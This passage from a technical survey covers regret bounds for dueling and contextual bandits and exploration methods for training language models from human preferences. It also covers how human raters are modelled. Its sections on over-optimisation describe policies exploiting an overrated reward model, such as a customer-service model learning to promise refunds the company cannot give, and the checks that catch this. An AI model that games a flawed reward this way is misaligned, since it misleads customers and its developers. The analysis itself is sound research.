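| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | No safe number exists |
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

Even with the best possible stopping rule, committing doubles the regret compared with never committing. The reason is easiest to see when the gap between the two options is unknown. A learner that explores both options equally has n observations of each, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n. A learner that never commits uses the better option far more often, so its estimate of that option's average is almost exact. After n uses of the poor option, the variance of the difference is only about 1/n, so this learner needs half as many uses of the poor option to reach the same level of evidence.

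The result depends on the assumption that exploration alternates between the options. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), which restates these bounds, repeats the warning that a standard adaptive method with an endless exploration phase would otherwise count as explore-then-commit and have no extra regret. The doubling can also shrink when there are more options. If one option is better than K − 1 equally poor ones, Garivier and colleagues show that explore-then-commit with a well-designed exploration phase has at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the optimal regret, or 1.33 times for ten options. They conjecture that the factor stays close to two when two options are far better than the rest.

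Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, remove the loss by exploring and committing twice:

1. Use both options equally until one looks better.
2. Use that option until it has about (log T)² observations, and record its average.
3. Use only the other option until its average is clearly above or below the recorded one.
4. Use the better option for all the remaining rounds.

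Step 1 can be short because a wrong choice there lasts only through step 2. In step 3, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from one option, as it does for a learner that never commits. The regret therefore has the same constant as that learner's, which is 2 when the gap is unknown and 1/2 when it is known. A version that checks the results only at preset times also has this constant, and its expected number of batches doesn't grow with T.

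These results apply to very long horizons. With 100,000 rounds, (log T)² is only 133, and an average of 133 observations has a standard error of 0.087, which is large compared with a gap of, say, 0.2. Jin and colleagues also give a version with a good guarantee for small gaps, but its theorem sets the length of step 2 at (log T)¹⁰, which is longer than the whole horizon unless T exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵.

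With preference queries, step 2 would compare the chosen option with itself, which gives the learner no information. A learner that never commits therefore loses its advantage, because it can't learn about the better option by choosing only that option either. With two options, only a query that shows both is informative. When the gap is small, both kinds of learner need about log T/(2Δ²) of these queries, with Δ now measured in win probability. The factor of two therefore disappears for a duel between two options, provided that the explore-then-commit learner stops exploring when the evidence is clear.

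Adaptive methods for comparisons have to gain their advantage from avoiding poor options sooner than a fixed list allows, and from responding when new customers bring options that nobody has compared.

### Regret when a linear reward exists

In each round of a *contextual dueling bandit*, the learner sees a new set of options and picks two. Saha and Gopalan prove that if the reward is linear in d features and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, MaxInP has regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and κ (the largest inverse slope of the logistic function). Sta'D has regret of order √(dT log K) with K options per round, which is lower unless K is exponentially large in d.

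The difference comes from the confidence intervals. MaxInP's queries depend on earlier answers, so it has to use a wider interval. Within each stage of Sta'D, the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers stored in that stage, so the narrower interval for a fixed list of queries applies. Sta'D therefore has some of explore-then-commit's separation between collecting answers and using them, even though it never stops adapting.

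*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proves that no method can achieve regret below order d√T if each feature can take any value from −1 to 1. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the lower bound is √(dT). Both bounds hold even for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options, so showing customers only the better reply doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

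For 10 features and 50 options, here is how these rates compare with the earlier estimate for a fixed exploration phase, ignoring constants, logarithms in T and κ:

| Rounds T | Fixed exploration phase | MaxInP | Sta'D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8,800 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 189,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 |

The advantage of adapting grows with the horizon, but it depends on the shape of the option set. When the set is curved, the fixed phase also has regret of order √(dT).

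The proofs also rely on some initial exploration. CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, starts with a random phase. It then picks one option by adding random noise to the estimated rewards, and a second with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. Its theorem requires a random phase of more than d² log T/(μ²ρ) rounds, where d is the number of features, T is the total number of rounds, μ is the smallest slope, and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how well the features span the space. With 10 features, 100,000 rounds and a weight vector of length 1, the random phase must last at least 3.7 million rounds, but Bengs and colleagues used 500 in their experiments.

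Simulations don't settle which rule is best. Saha and Gopalan found that MaxInP clearly beat older methods, while Bengs and colleagues, who used a formula to set the width of the intervals, found it only slightly better than random choice and far behind CoLSTIM. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tuned the width separately for each method and found CoLSTIM only slightly ahead, so much of the earlier gap may have come from how the width was set. CoLSTIM is much faster, though, taking about 7 seconds in total to choose the pairs, compared with about 160 for MaxInP.

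### Easy answers and lopsided pairs

The d√T rate assumes answers that are as noisy as possible. Di and colleagues replace T with the total variance of the answers. An answer that goes one way with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.05 when one option wins 95% of the time. Their algorithm, VACDB, eliminates options in layers like Sta'D, but estimates the variance in each layer and narrows its intervals when the answers are consistent. Its regret is of order

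κd√(σ₁² + … + σ_T²),

plus a term that depends on d and κ but grows only logarithmically with T. Here σₜ² is the variance of the answer in round t. Di and colleagues point out that if the answers were free of noise, the regret would be only about d.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, low variance doesn't improve this bound. The variance of an answer equals the slope of the logistic function at the query's reward gap, so consistent answers mean a large κ. If every query had a gap of 5, the variance would be 0.0066 and κ at least 150, which gives a bound of about 12d√T. If every query were a tie, the bound would be 2d√T. In the simulations, regret fell as the variance decreased, so the algorithm may perform better than its bound. The assumption that the chance of winning changes smoothly with the gap also rules out noiseless answers.

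The September 2026 paper of Ben Yahmed and colleagues deals with κ more directly. For linear rewards, GINOP has regret of order

d√T + κd³,

where earlier bounds had κd√T. As the learner improves, both options in its queries are close to the best, so their gap is near zero and the logistic function is at its steepest. Lopsided pairs matter only early on. In that sense, learning from comparisons is eventually as efficient as observing the rewards. A fixed list gets no such benefit, because it keeps including pairs whose answers are nearly certain.

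The first term, which is 2d√T with its constant, can take many rounds to overtake κd³. If gaps can be as large as 5 and there are 10 features, κd³ is 150,000, and the first term exceeds it only after about 56 million rounds. In simulations with 2,000 rounds and 30 options, GINOP still had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB.

For linear rewards, Di and colleagues had already chosen both options in one step, both within VACDB and as a separate method. Their rule is essentially the same as that of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, who present the one-step choice as a distinguishing feature. The more important contributions of Ben Yahmed and colleagues are their analysis and its extension to nonlinear rewards. However, there is no generally efficient way to compute the interval for a gap when the class of possible rewards is complicated.

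### When optimism asks the wrong questions

A learner that keeps adapting can still choose its queries poorly. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied three optimistic methods for training language models and showed that the methods' queries can fail to reduce the uncertainty that matters.

In a version of their first example, the fast reply has a reward of 1 and the detailed and friendly replies have a reward of 0. A method called VPO draws both replies in a query from its current policy. It then searches for a reward that fits the answers and also makes the best policy's advantage over a fixed baseline as large as possible. The baseline here is to always send the fast reply.

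The first query draws from the three replies at random, so there is a 4/9 chance that it doesn't include the fast one. In that case, the answer concerns only the detailed and friendly replies, and is equally consistent with both being much better or much worse than the fast reply. An optimistic learner assumes they are much better. Its new policy therefore almost never sends the fast reply, and the next query compares the detailed and friendly replies again. The gap between these two and the fast reply remains untested, so the learner stays optimistic about it.

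Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round for about e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 10²¹ rounds for β = 0.02, a value used for language models.

An obvious repair is to draw the second reply from the fixed reference model, as the two other methods, XPO and SELM, can be seen as doing. This fails when the reference model is poor, because the learner gains little information from near-certain wins over bad replies. The proven loss is much smaller in this case, at 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64. If the reference model produces each good reply once in 1,000 attempts and r_max is 10, the loss lasts about 1,000 rounds, so the proof guarantees only about 0.16 of expected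 regret.

Li and Yan's own method compares one reply from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and uses the current policy as the baseline. Suppose the learner has been sending detailed and friendly replies. The fast reply is untested relative to that policy, so optimism now favours it. The next query can then compare a fast reply with one of the others and measure the missing gap. The regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of replies and r_max. The exponent of T is 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 0.667 for β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding the exponential factor requires a somewhat worse dependence on T. The proof covers a finite list of replies to a single prompt.

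Explore-then-commit handles this example easily. With a fixed list of 20 queries for each of the three pairs, fast would lead both rivals by at least two standard errors on average. But this doesn't show that learners should separate the phases, because the trap comes from being optimistic about one difference while asking about another. MaxInP and GINOP choose queries using the uncertainty of each pair's own gap, so they would also soon compare fast with the others.

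Cost is a stronger argument for separation. As stated, all of these adaptive methods require an answer in every round. With 100,000 customers and a price of 0.1 per answer, the answers alone cost 10,000. The fixed plan cost about 4,100 in total, including the losses from a wrong choice, in the earlier example with the same price and ten features, where customers never see the losing drafts.

### Asking only when the answer could matter

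When only one option is left for a customer, Sta'D and VACDB show it twice and never use the answer, so they could skip that query. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed to avoid unnecessary queries. In each round, the learner lists every action ranked first by at least one preference function that still fits the earlier answers. If the list contains only one action, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks for a comparison.

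If the best action always leads by at least Δ, the number of queries is of order d²/Δ² and the regret is of order d/Δ, where d now measures the complexity of the class of preference functions. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 queries, or 1% of a million rounds, ignoring constants. The method doesn't require Δ as an input, and unlike an explore-then-commit learner, it can resume querying when an unfamiliar kind of customer arrives. But if the best action is only slightly ahead in many rounds, the method may query in every round, with regret of order √T.

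Adapting can also help a learner that commits at the end. PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), from *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), searches for a good policy in an unknown environment. It starts with existing comparisons and keeps a probability distribution over the reward and the dynamics. In each episode, it draws two combinations of reward and dynamics, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies, and requests a comparison of the two trajectories. At the end, it outputs one policy.

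Only PSPL's final policy is evaluated, so the method does not need to avoid bad behaviour while it explores. It adapts to choose better queries. Unlike REGIME, it can stop querying policies that people clearly dislike, but it has to wait for an answer after each episode.

### The methods side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms in T. K is the number of options, d is the number of features (or the complexity of the class, for selective querying), and Δ is the smallest lead of the best option. Each time the learner has to wait for answers before continuing counts as one round of human contact. The first row includes the factor κ that the earlier budget calculations left out.

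| Method | Main assumptions | Regret | Labels | Rounds of human contact | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design, then commit | Linear reward, known options | (κ²d)^(1/3) T^(2/3); κ√(dT) if the options are curved | Same order as the regret | 1 | One design and one fit |
| Stop when clear, then commit | Two options | 1/Δ | 1/Δ² | Up to 1/Δ² | Counting wins |
| MaxInP | Linear reward, varied contexts | κd√T | T | T | A fit and a search over pairs in each round |
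| CoLSTIM | Linear reward, varied contexts | κd√T | T | T | A fit and two quick searches in each round |
| FGTS.CDB | Linear reward | κd√T | T | T | Approximate sampling in each round |
| Sta'D | Linear reward, K options per round | κ√(dT log K) | Up to T | Up to T | Fits and eliminations in stages |
| VACDB | Linear reward | κd√(total variance) | Up to T | Up to T | Fits and eliminations in layers |
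| GINOP | Known class of rewards; regret shown for linear ones | d√T + κd³ | T | T | A joint search over pairs; hard for complicated classes |
| Method of Li and Yan | One prompt, finite list of replies, KL penalty β | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | T | T | An optimistic fit in each round |
| Selective querying | Known class of preference functions | Smaller of √T and d/Δ | Smaller of T and d²/Δ² | Same as labels | Checking which actions could still be best |
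| PSPL | Prior over rewards and dynamics | Judged by the final policy only | One per episode | One per episode | Planning two policies per episode |

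## Collecting preferences once or in rounds for language models

The standard way to train a language model on people's preferences is an explore-then-commit method. As Chen and colleagues describe it, it works like this:

1. Take a *reference model*, usually a language model that has learned to imitate good replies.
2. Draw prompts at random and have the reference model write two replies to each.
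3. Ask people which reply is better, and fit a *reward model* to their answers by maximum likelihood.
4. Train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Once step 4 begins, the reward model is frozen and people give no more feedback. Only the final model's quality matters, because customers never see the intermediate versions.

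The guarantees for designed queries don't directly apply to language models. They assume that the learner chooses comparisons to cover every direction that matters in feature space, but here the comparisons are limited to responses the reference model generates. They also assume fixed features, while a reward model is a neural network whose features change during training.

The penalty changes what the learner commits to. If β is the weight of the penalty and r̂ is the estimated reward, the best policy gives reply y to prompt x with probability proportional to

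π_ref(y | x) × e^(r̂(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. The learner therefore commits to a reweighted version of the reference model, not to a single best reply.

### What goes wrong after the commitment

The formula also shows how a small error in the reward model can grow. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overestimates a reply's reward by 0.5, the odds of that reply are too high by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

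Suppose one in 1,000 of the company's drafts promises a refund that the company can't give. These replies have a true reward of −1, and all the others have a reward of 0. Of 1,000 random queries, only about two compare a false promise with an ordinary reply. If nothing else in the data helps, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.6, so the reward model could easily put the false promises at +0.5. Training would then have these results:

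| | Replies with a false promise | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Trained with β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | −0.96 |

This is *over-optimisation*, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, so the frozen reward model can't reveal the problem.

A second round of queries would reveal it. If the model trained with β = 0.1 wrote the next 2,000 drafts, about 225 of the 1,000 queries would compare a false promise with an ordinary reply, and the standard error would fall to about 0.15. Training pushes the model towards replies that the reward model overrates, so queries about its replies tend to test the estimates that most need checking.

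Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2022 by training smaller reward models on labels from a large one, which stood in for people. When they generated many replies and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve d(a − bd), where a and b are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b.

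More recent experiments show that fresh answers don't always prevent a collapse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods get much worse after enough training, even though they keep updating the reward model. Going back to an earlier saved version or training more slowly helped, but both gave worse results than the paper's own remedy.

Another, milder sign is that replies get longer. In the 2025 experiments of Chen and colleagues, three rounds of a standard method made the replies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters 91% longer, and their own method doubled the length. Longer replies may be better, and the standard method also raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10% to 36%.

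Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and also tested other abilities. The standard method raised the average score given by the model that supplied the preference labels from −7.9 to about 0. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.4% to 31.2%, a drop only slightly larger than the reported margin of error. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 72% to 77%.

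### Better questions for a one-off collection

A company can improve its reward model without extra rounds by choosing its prompts more carefully. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In its example, all but one of N prompts test the same feature. A learner that makes T queries, with T far smaller than N, picks the wrong reply to the remaining prompt with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.

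With 10,000 prompts and 100 queries, this happens at least 98% of the time and lowers the reward on that prompt by about 9.2. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, but averaged over all the prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The result therefore matters most to a company that can't tolerate a single terrible reply.

Das and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm, APO, that greedily selects queries by uncertainty, using fixed features from the language model. They collected labels in batches, but a company could compute the whole list of queries beforehand.

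Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, using a pool of 5,000 labelled pairs. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The policy trained with 500 of APO's labels also beat the one trained with 2,000 random labels in 60% of comparisons. In a second experiment, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and 2,000 labels for each method, APO again won 60% of comparisons. However, they built the 5,000-pair pool so that the two reviews in more than half of the pairs had similar rewards, which makes careful selection more valuable than usual.

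In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) present ADPO, which collects a label only when the model is uncertain about a pair and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 62,000 pairs. With about half the labels, ADPO scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a group of standard benchmarks than training with all the labels.

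The risk is that the learner trains on a confident mistake without ever asking anyone about it. Their related algorithm has a query bound of the same form, d²/Δ², as Sekhari and colleagues' selective method, but the learner must know Δ, the smallest margin by which the best reply leads, to set its threshold for asking.

### Learning between questions

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences in rounds, using earlier answers to choose later questions. The learner asked 32 questions at a time and then updated its reward model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 replies, and the learner chose two of them to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the preferences in place of people.

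To represent uncertainty, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ten small networks on top of the language model. Thompson sampling, which here means comparing the replies scored highest by two randomly chosen networks, performed as well with roughly 3,000 queries as choosing pairs at random did with 30,000. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain result, a rule they call infomax, worked well at first but later fell far behind. They suggest that infomax wasted queries on replies already known to be poor.

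They also followed one pair of replies, of which the simulated person preferred the first 57.5% of the time. A learner that tracked only its best estimate settled on the wrong reply. The learner with ten networks was also wrong at times, but its margin of error still included the right answer, and later queries corrected the mistake.

In that study the language model itself never changed, and the final system simply wrote 100 replies and returned the one with the highest estimated reward. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applied Thompson sampling fully online, with the language model learning too. Asghari and colleagues then compared four ways of collecting answers on a much larger scale, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

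| Method | Replies in each query | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random replies from the starting model | Once, after all the answers |
| Periodic | Two random replies from the latest model | After every 25,600 answers, with training restarted each time |
| Online | Two random replies from the latest model | After every 64 answers |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair among 16 replies from the latest model | After every 64 answers |

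All three alternatives did better than offline collection, and the information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it did as well as offline collection did with 200,000. The labels again came from a simulator, this time based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

To find the most informative pair, the method picks the two replies for which the predictions of 100 small networks vary most. This is essentially infomax, which did poorly in 2024. It probably succeeds here partly because the replies now come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer queries are wasted on poor replies.

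To remedy the collapse in training, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to the training signal for each reply. The usual signal is the reply's estimated chance of beating the other reply, minus one half. Without the constant, the two signals sum to zero, so training pushes the loser down as hard as it pushes the winner up. Adding the constant favours replies that the model already produces.

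Better questions account for only part of the tenfold saving. The online methods also train the language model on the best and worst of 16 replies, while the offline method trains it on random pairs. The offline method, however, gets extra help. Asghari and colleagues saved the model every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 labels there are about 20 versions to test, which takes some 20,000 extra judgments that a real company would have to pay for but that don't count towards the budget.

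They also project that by the time the online method has a million labels, it will need only a thousandth as many as the offline method. This extrapolates the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many as the data covers.

### Rewarding the model for trying something new

Frequent updates don't help if the model never writes the best reply. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show how this can happen with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best penalised policy π gives

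r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)).

Every policy implies a set of reward differences, and DPO picks the policy whose implied differences make people's answers most probable. In online DPO, the latest policy generates both replies in each query.

If the reference model rarely writes the better reply, people may never see it. Xie and colleagues prove that, even with only two possible replies, online DPO can lose at least 1/8 in every round for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01.

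XPO changes one line of DPO. One reply in each query comes from the latest policy and the other from a fixed model, such as the reference model. XPO adds a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of the fixed model's replies, which pushes the policy towards replies it hasn't tried. The guarantee requires only that some distribution of replies could cover everything the candidate policies might write, so the reference model no longer has to cover the good replies.

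The number of queries XPO needs still grows as e^(4R_max)/ε², leaving out smaller factors, where R_max is the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO, which replaces weak opponents, avoids this exponential growth. Its exploration bonus is the policy's predicted chance of beating the current opponent, so it can't exceed 1 however large the reward gap is. Each new opponent only has to improve on the last by a constant amount of reward, so about R_max opponents are enough.

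SE-POPO needs on the order of dR_max⁷/ε² labels if win probabilities are linear in d features. For R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while e^(4R_max) is about 485 million. Chen and colleagues ran a simplified version because computing the full bonus requires the model to generate new replies throughout training, which was too slow. They kept only a term that lowers the probability of the opponent's replies, which makes SE-POPO much more like XPO in practice.

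DEPO (Zhang et al., 2026) calculates its bonus from earlier comparisons. It summarises each reply with 512 features from the language model's internal activations, builds the information matrix V from the pairs already compared, and adds a multiple of √(zᵀV⁻¹z) to the reply's predicted advantage. In principle, this draws the model towards replies that differ from their opponents in ways that earlier comparisons have tested little.

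Zhang and colleagues compared all four methods over three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another reward model supplied the labels and judged the responses for the first three columns. AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge.

| Method | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | AlpacaEval 2 after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.4% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |
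| XPO | 62.6% | 67.3% | 72.9% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 62.5% | 68.2% | 73.2% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | 62.6% | 68.9% | 74.1% | 41.6% |

The second and third rounds raised DPO's win rate by 10 points, while the best bonus added less than 2 points. Each round also brought new labels, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from comparing newer replies. DEPO's lead was larger on programming problems, where test results replaced preferences. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO.

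DEPO's regret bound replaces a factor of d with √(d/γ), where γ measures how evenly the queries cover the features. The new factor is never smaller than d, because Zhang and colleagues assume that comparison vectors have length at most 1, which means γ can't exceed 1/d. So even with good coverage, the change is not the improvement they present it as. The bound also keeps a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

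It is also unclear whether the uncertainty term explains the results. The printed training objective adds it inside a logistic function, where its typical value is 0.02. At that size, it changes the bonus's effect on the policy by at most about 2%. The formula also raises the probability of the opponent's replies, while XPO and SE-POPO lower it.

Where the replies come from may matter more than the bonus. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of DPO. The first drew both replies from the latest model, and the second drew one from the latest model and one from the reference model. After three rounds, the two versions beat the starting model about equally often, at 91% and 89%, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two averages, judging by its text and main results.) The second version beat the reference model so easily that it had stopped learning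 from the comparisons. Xie and colleagues warn, however, that drawing both replies from the latest model can also prevent exploration, even with a good reference model.

### What each round costs

In the experiments with repeated rounds, reward models or automatic tests usually supplied the labels, so the learner did not have to wait for slower human raters. In the setup of Asghari and colleagues, collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means waiting for 313 batches. This would take 13 days if human raters needed an hour per batch, and more than ten months if they needed a day. By contrast, 200 raters who each label 100 pairs a day could finish a one-off list of 200,000 pairs in ten days.

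The online method needs 180,000 fewer labels but 312 more waits. It is therefore cheaper only if each wait, including the expense of idle computers and staff, costs less than buying about 580 labels.

Periodic collection needs only about eight rounds for 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues found that shorter periods work better, but their periodic method retrains on all the data each time. With K equal rounds, that takes about (K + 1)/2 times as much training as training once on all the data, or 4.5 times as much for eight rounds and about 50 times for a hundred. Updating the existing models avoids this extra training, but engineers have to run labelling, reply generation and training as one continuous system and guard against collapse.

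A few large rounds are often a reasonable compromise. Raters can work in parallel within each round, and in later rounds they judge the kinds of replies that the trained model writes. Xie and colleagues say that XPO's guarantee also holds with fewer updates and larger batches.

### What to measure before freezing a reward model

Developers can test a reward model on comparisons held back from the original collection, but these comparisons contain the reference model's replies. The reward model can therefore score well and still make serious errors on the replies that the trained model will write.

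A small trial commitment is a better test. The company trains a draft policy, has it and the reference model answer 400 new prompts, and asks people which replies are better. Suppose the reward model predicts that the draft policy will win 80% of the time, but the policy wins only 65%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The company should add the new comparisons to its data and refit the reward model before going further.

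It should also repeat the test with several penalty weights. Five versions with 400 comparisons each take 2,000 labels, or 1% of a collection of 200,000. If the estimated reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens but the true win rate starts to fall, the penalty has become too weak. The chosen version then needs a final test on new prompts, because the best of five results is probably partly luck.

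Chen and colleagues' 91% and 89% win rates show that beating the reference model isn't enough. People should also compare pairs of the draft policy's own replies, to check that the reward model can still distinguish good replies from slightly better ones.

Other checks need no new labels. The company can fit several reward models to the same preference labels and see whether their scores differ more for the draft policy's replies than for the reference model's. It can also look for sudden changes in reply length or in results on unrelated tests.

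The company can decide which labels to buy next by refitting the reward model on half of the original labels and testing both versions on the new comparisons. If the model trained on all the original labels is no more accurate, more labels of the same kind probably won't help, and the company should spend the rest of the budget on comparisons of the draft policy's replies.

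## Errors about the people who answer, and how to notice them

More answers reduce random error, but they don't correct a wrong model of the people answering. With such a model, the learner only becomes more certain of the wrong reward, and it can't detect the mistake once it has stopped asking questions.

### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Most reward-learning methods assume that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward, which is called the *partial-return* model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips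 have a total of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Their *regret* model scores a clip by how much its actions lose compared with the best available ones. (This is separate from the regret of the learner.) For action a in situation s, the loss is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the most reward the van can expect from s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect after taking action a. The model adds up these losses for each clip and applies the logistic function to the difference. Each step in the wrong direction loses 2, because the van also has to undo it. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

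The two models make the same predictions if nothing depends on chance and both clips run from the same starting point to the end of the task. Their predictions differ when clips are unfinished or when luck affects the outcome, such as when a lottery ticket wins even though buying it was a bad decision.

REGIME shows people whole trajectories, but luck in the outcomes can still lead it to the wrong policy. In the earlier example of the robot clearing a table, suppose each cleared cup is worth 1 and each broken cup −2. Clearing one cup at a time is then worth 2, stacking is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 0. If people judge the choice of policy rather than its outcome, they prefer "one at a time" to "stack" 73% of the time, even when the stack arrives safely. With a third of the queries on each pair and unlimited answers, the partial-return model gives each cleared cup a weight of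 0.27 and each broken cup +0.07. The learner then values stacking at 0.87 and one at a time at 0.53, so it commits to stacking.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. On held-out answers, the average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual answer) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret fits better, but neither model fits well. With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often, and with 180 or more, both models always did. However, some of the clips had been chosen to help the partial-return model, and without them it did worse than random driving.

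*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the wrong model often does little harm. If people judge decisions, the learner fits a function that is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action. A robot that treats this function as a reward still chooses the best actions if the estimate is accurate.

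The answers can't determine the overall level of the estimate, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length. If going round in a circle has a positive total, the robot will never finish its task. If every circle has a negative total, it will always finish, even when it should keep going. Treating the function as a reward changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this rule predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those 75.

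A robot that doesn't finish its task, or finishes when it shouldn't, is therefore a warning sign. A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where every step has zero reward, which helps to set the level of the rewards. This wouldn't help in the cup example, where the features describe only outcomes, so no choice of weights can represent the quality of a decision.

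Another option is to change the model of how people answer. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that partly accounts for what a clip leads to, without assuming people know as much about the environment as the regret model requires.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to change people's answers instead. Training people to calculate either partial return or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding preference model. When they then judged a different game, only the partial-return training still had a clear effect, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. Even so, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted the partial-return model.

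Rewording the question takes less effort than training people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect on how well the regret model fitted the answers. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and a closer fit didn't always produce a better reward. In one experiment, people trained on partial return gave answers that fitted that model closely, but the rewards learned from them led to worse behaviour.

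### When some people answer more carefully than others

Companies usually pool answers from many people and fit them as if one person had given them all. Suppose half of the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the other half click at random:

| True reward gap | Careful raters choose the better option | All raters choose the better option | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
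| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.08 |

The learned rewards are in the right order, but the largest gaps between them shrink the most. A 50% chance of gaining 5 is better than a certain gain of 2, but this learner assigns 0.54 to the gamble and 0.80 to the certain gain, so it would choose the certain gain however many answers it had.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that several well-known language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from one person, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They propose a model called the *Hidden Utility Bandit*. It has items with hidden rewards, arms that produce these items at random, and several people to ask, called teachers. Each teacher has a price and a reliability β, and chooses item i over item j with probability

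σ(β × (r(i) − r(j))).

At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare two items. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item it gets but not the reward.

*Active teacher selection* (ATS) keeps a probability distribution over the rewards and over what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of pulls and questions and takes the first step of the most promising one, so it chooses both when to ask and whom to ask.

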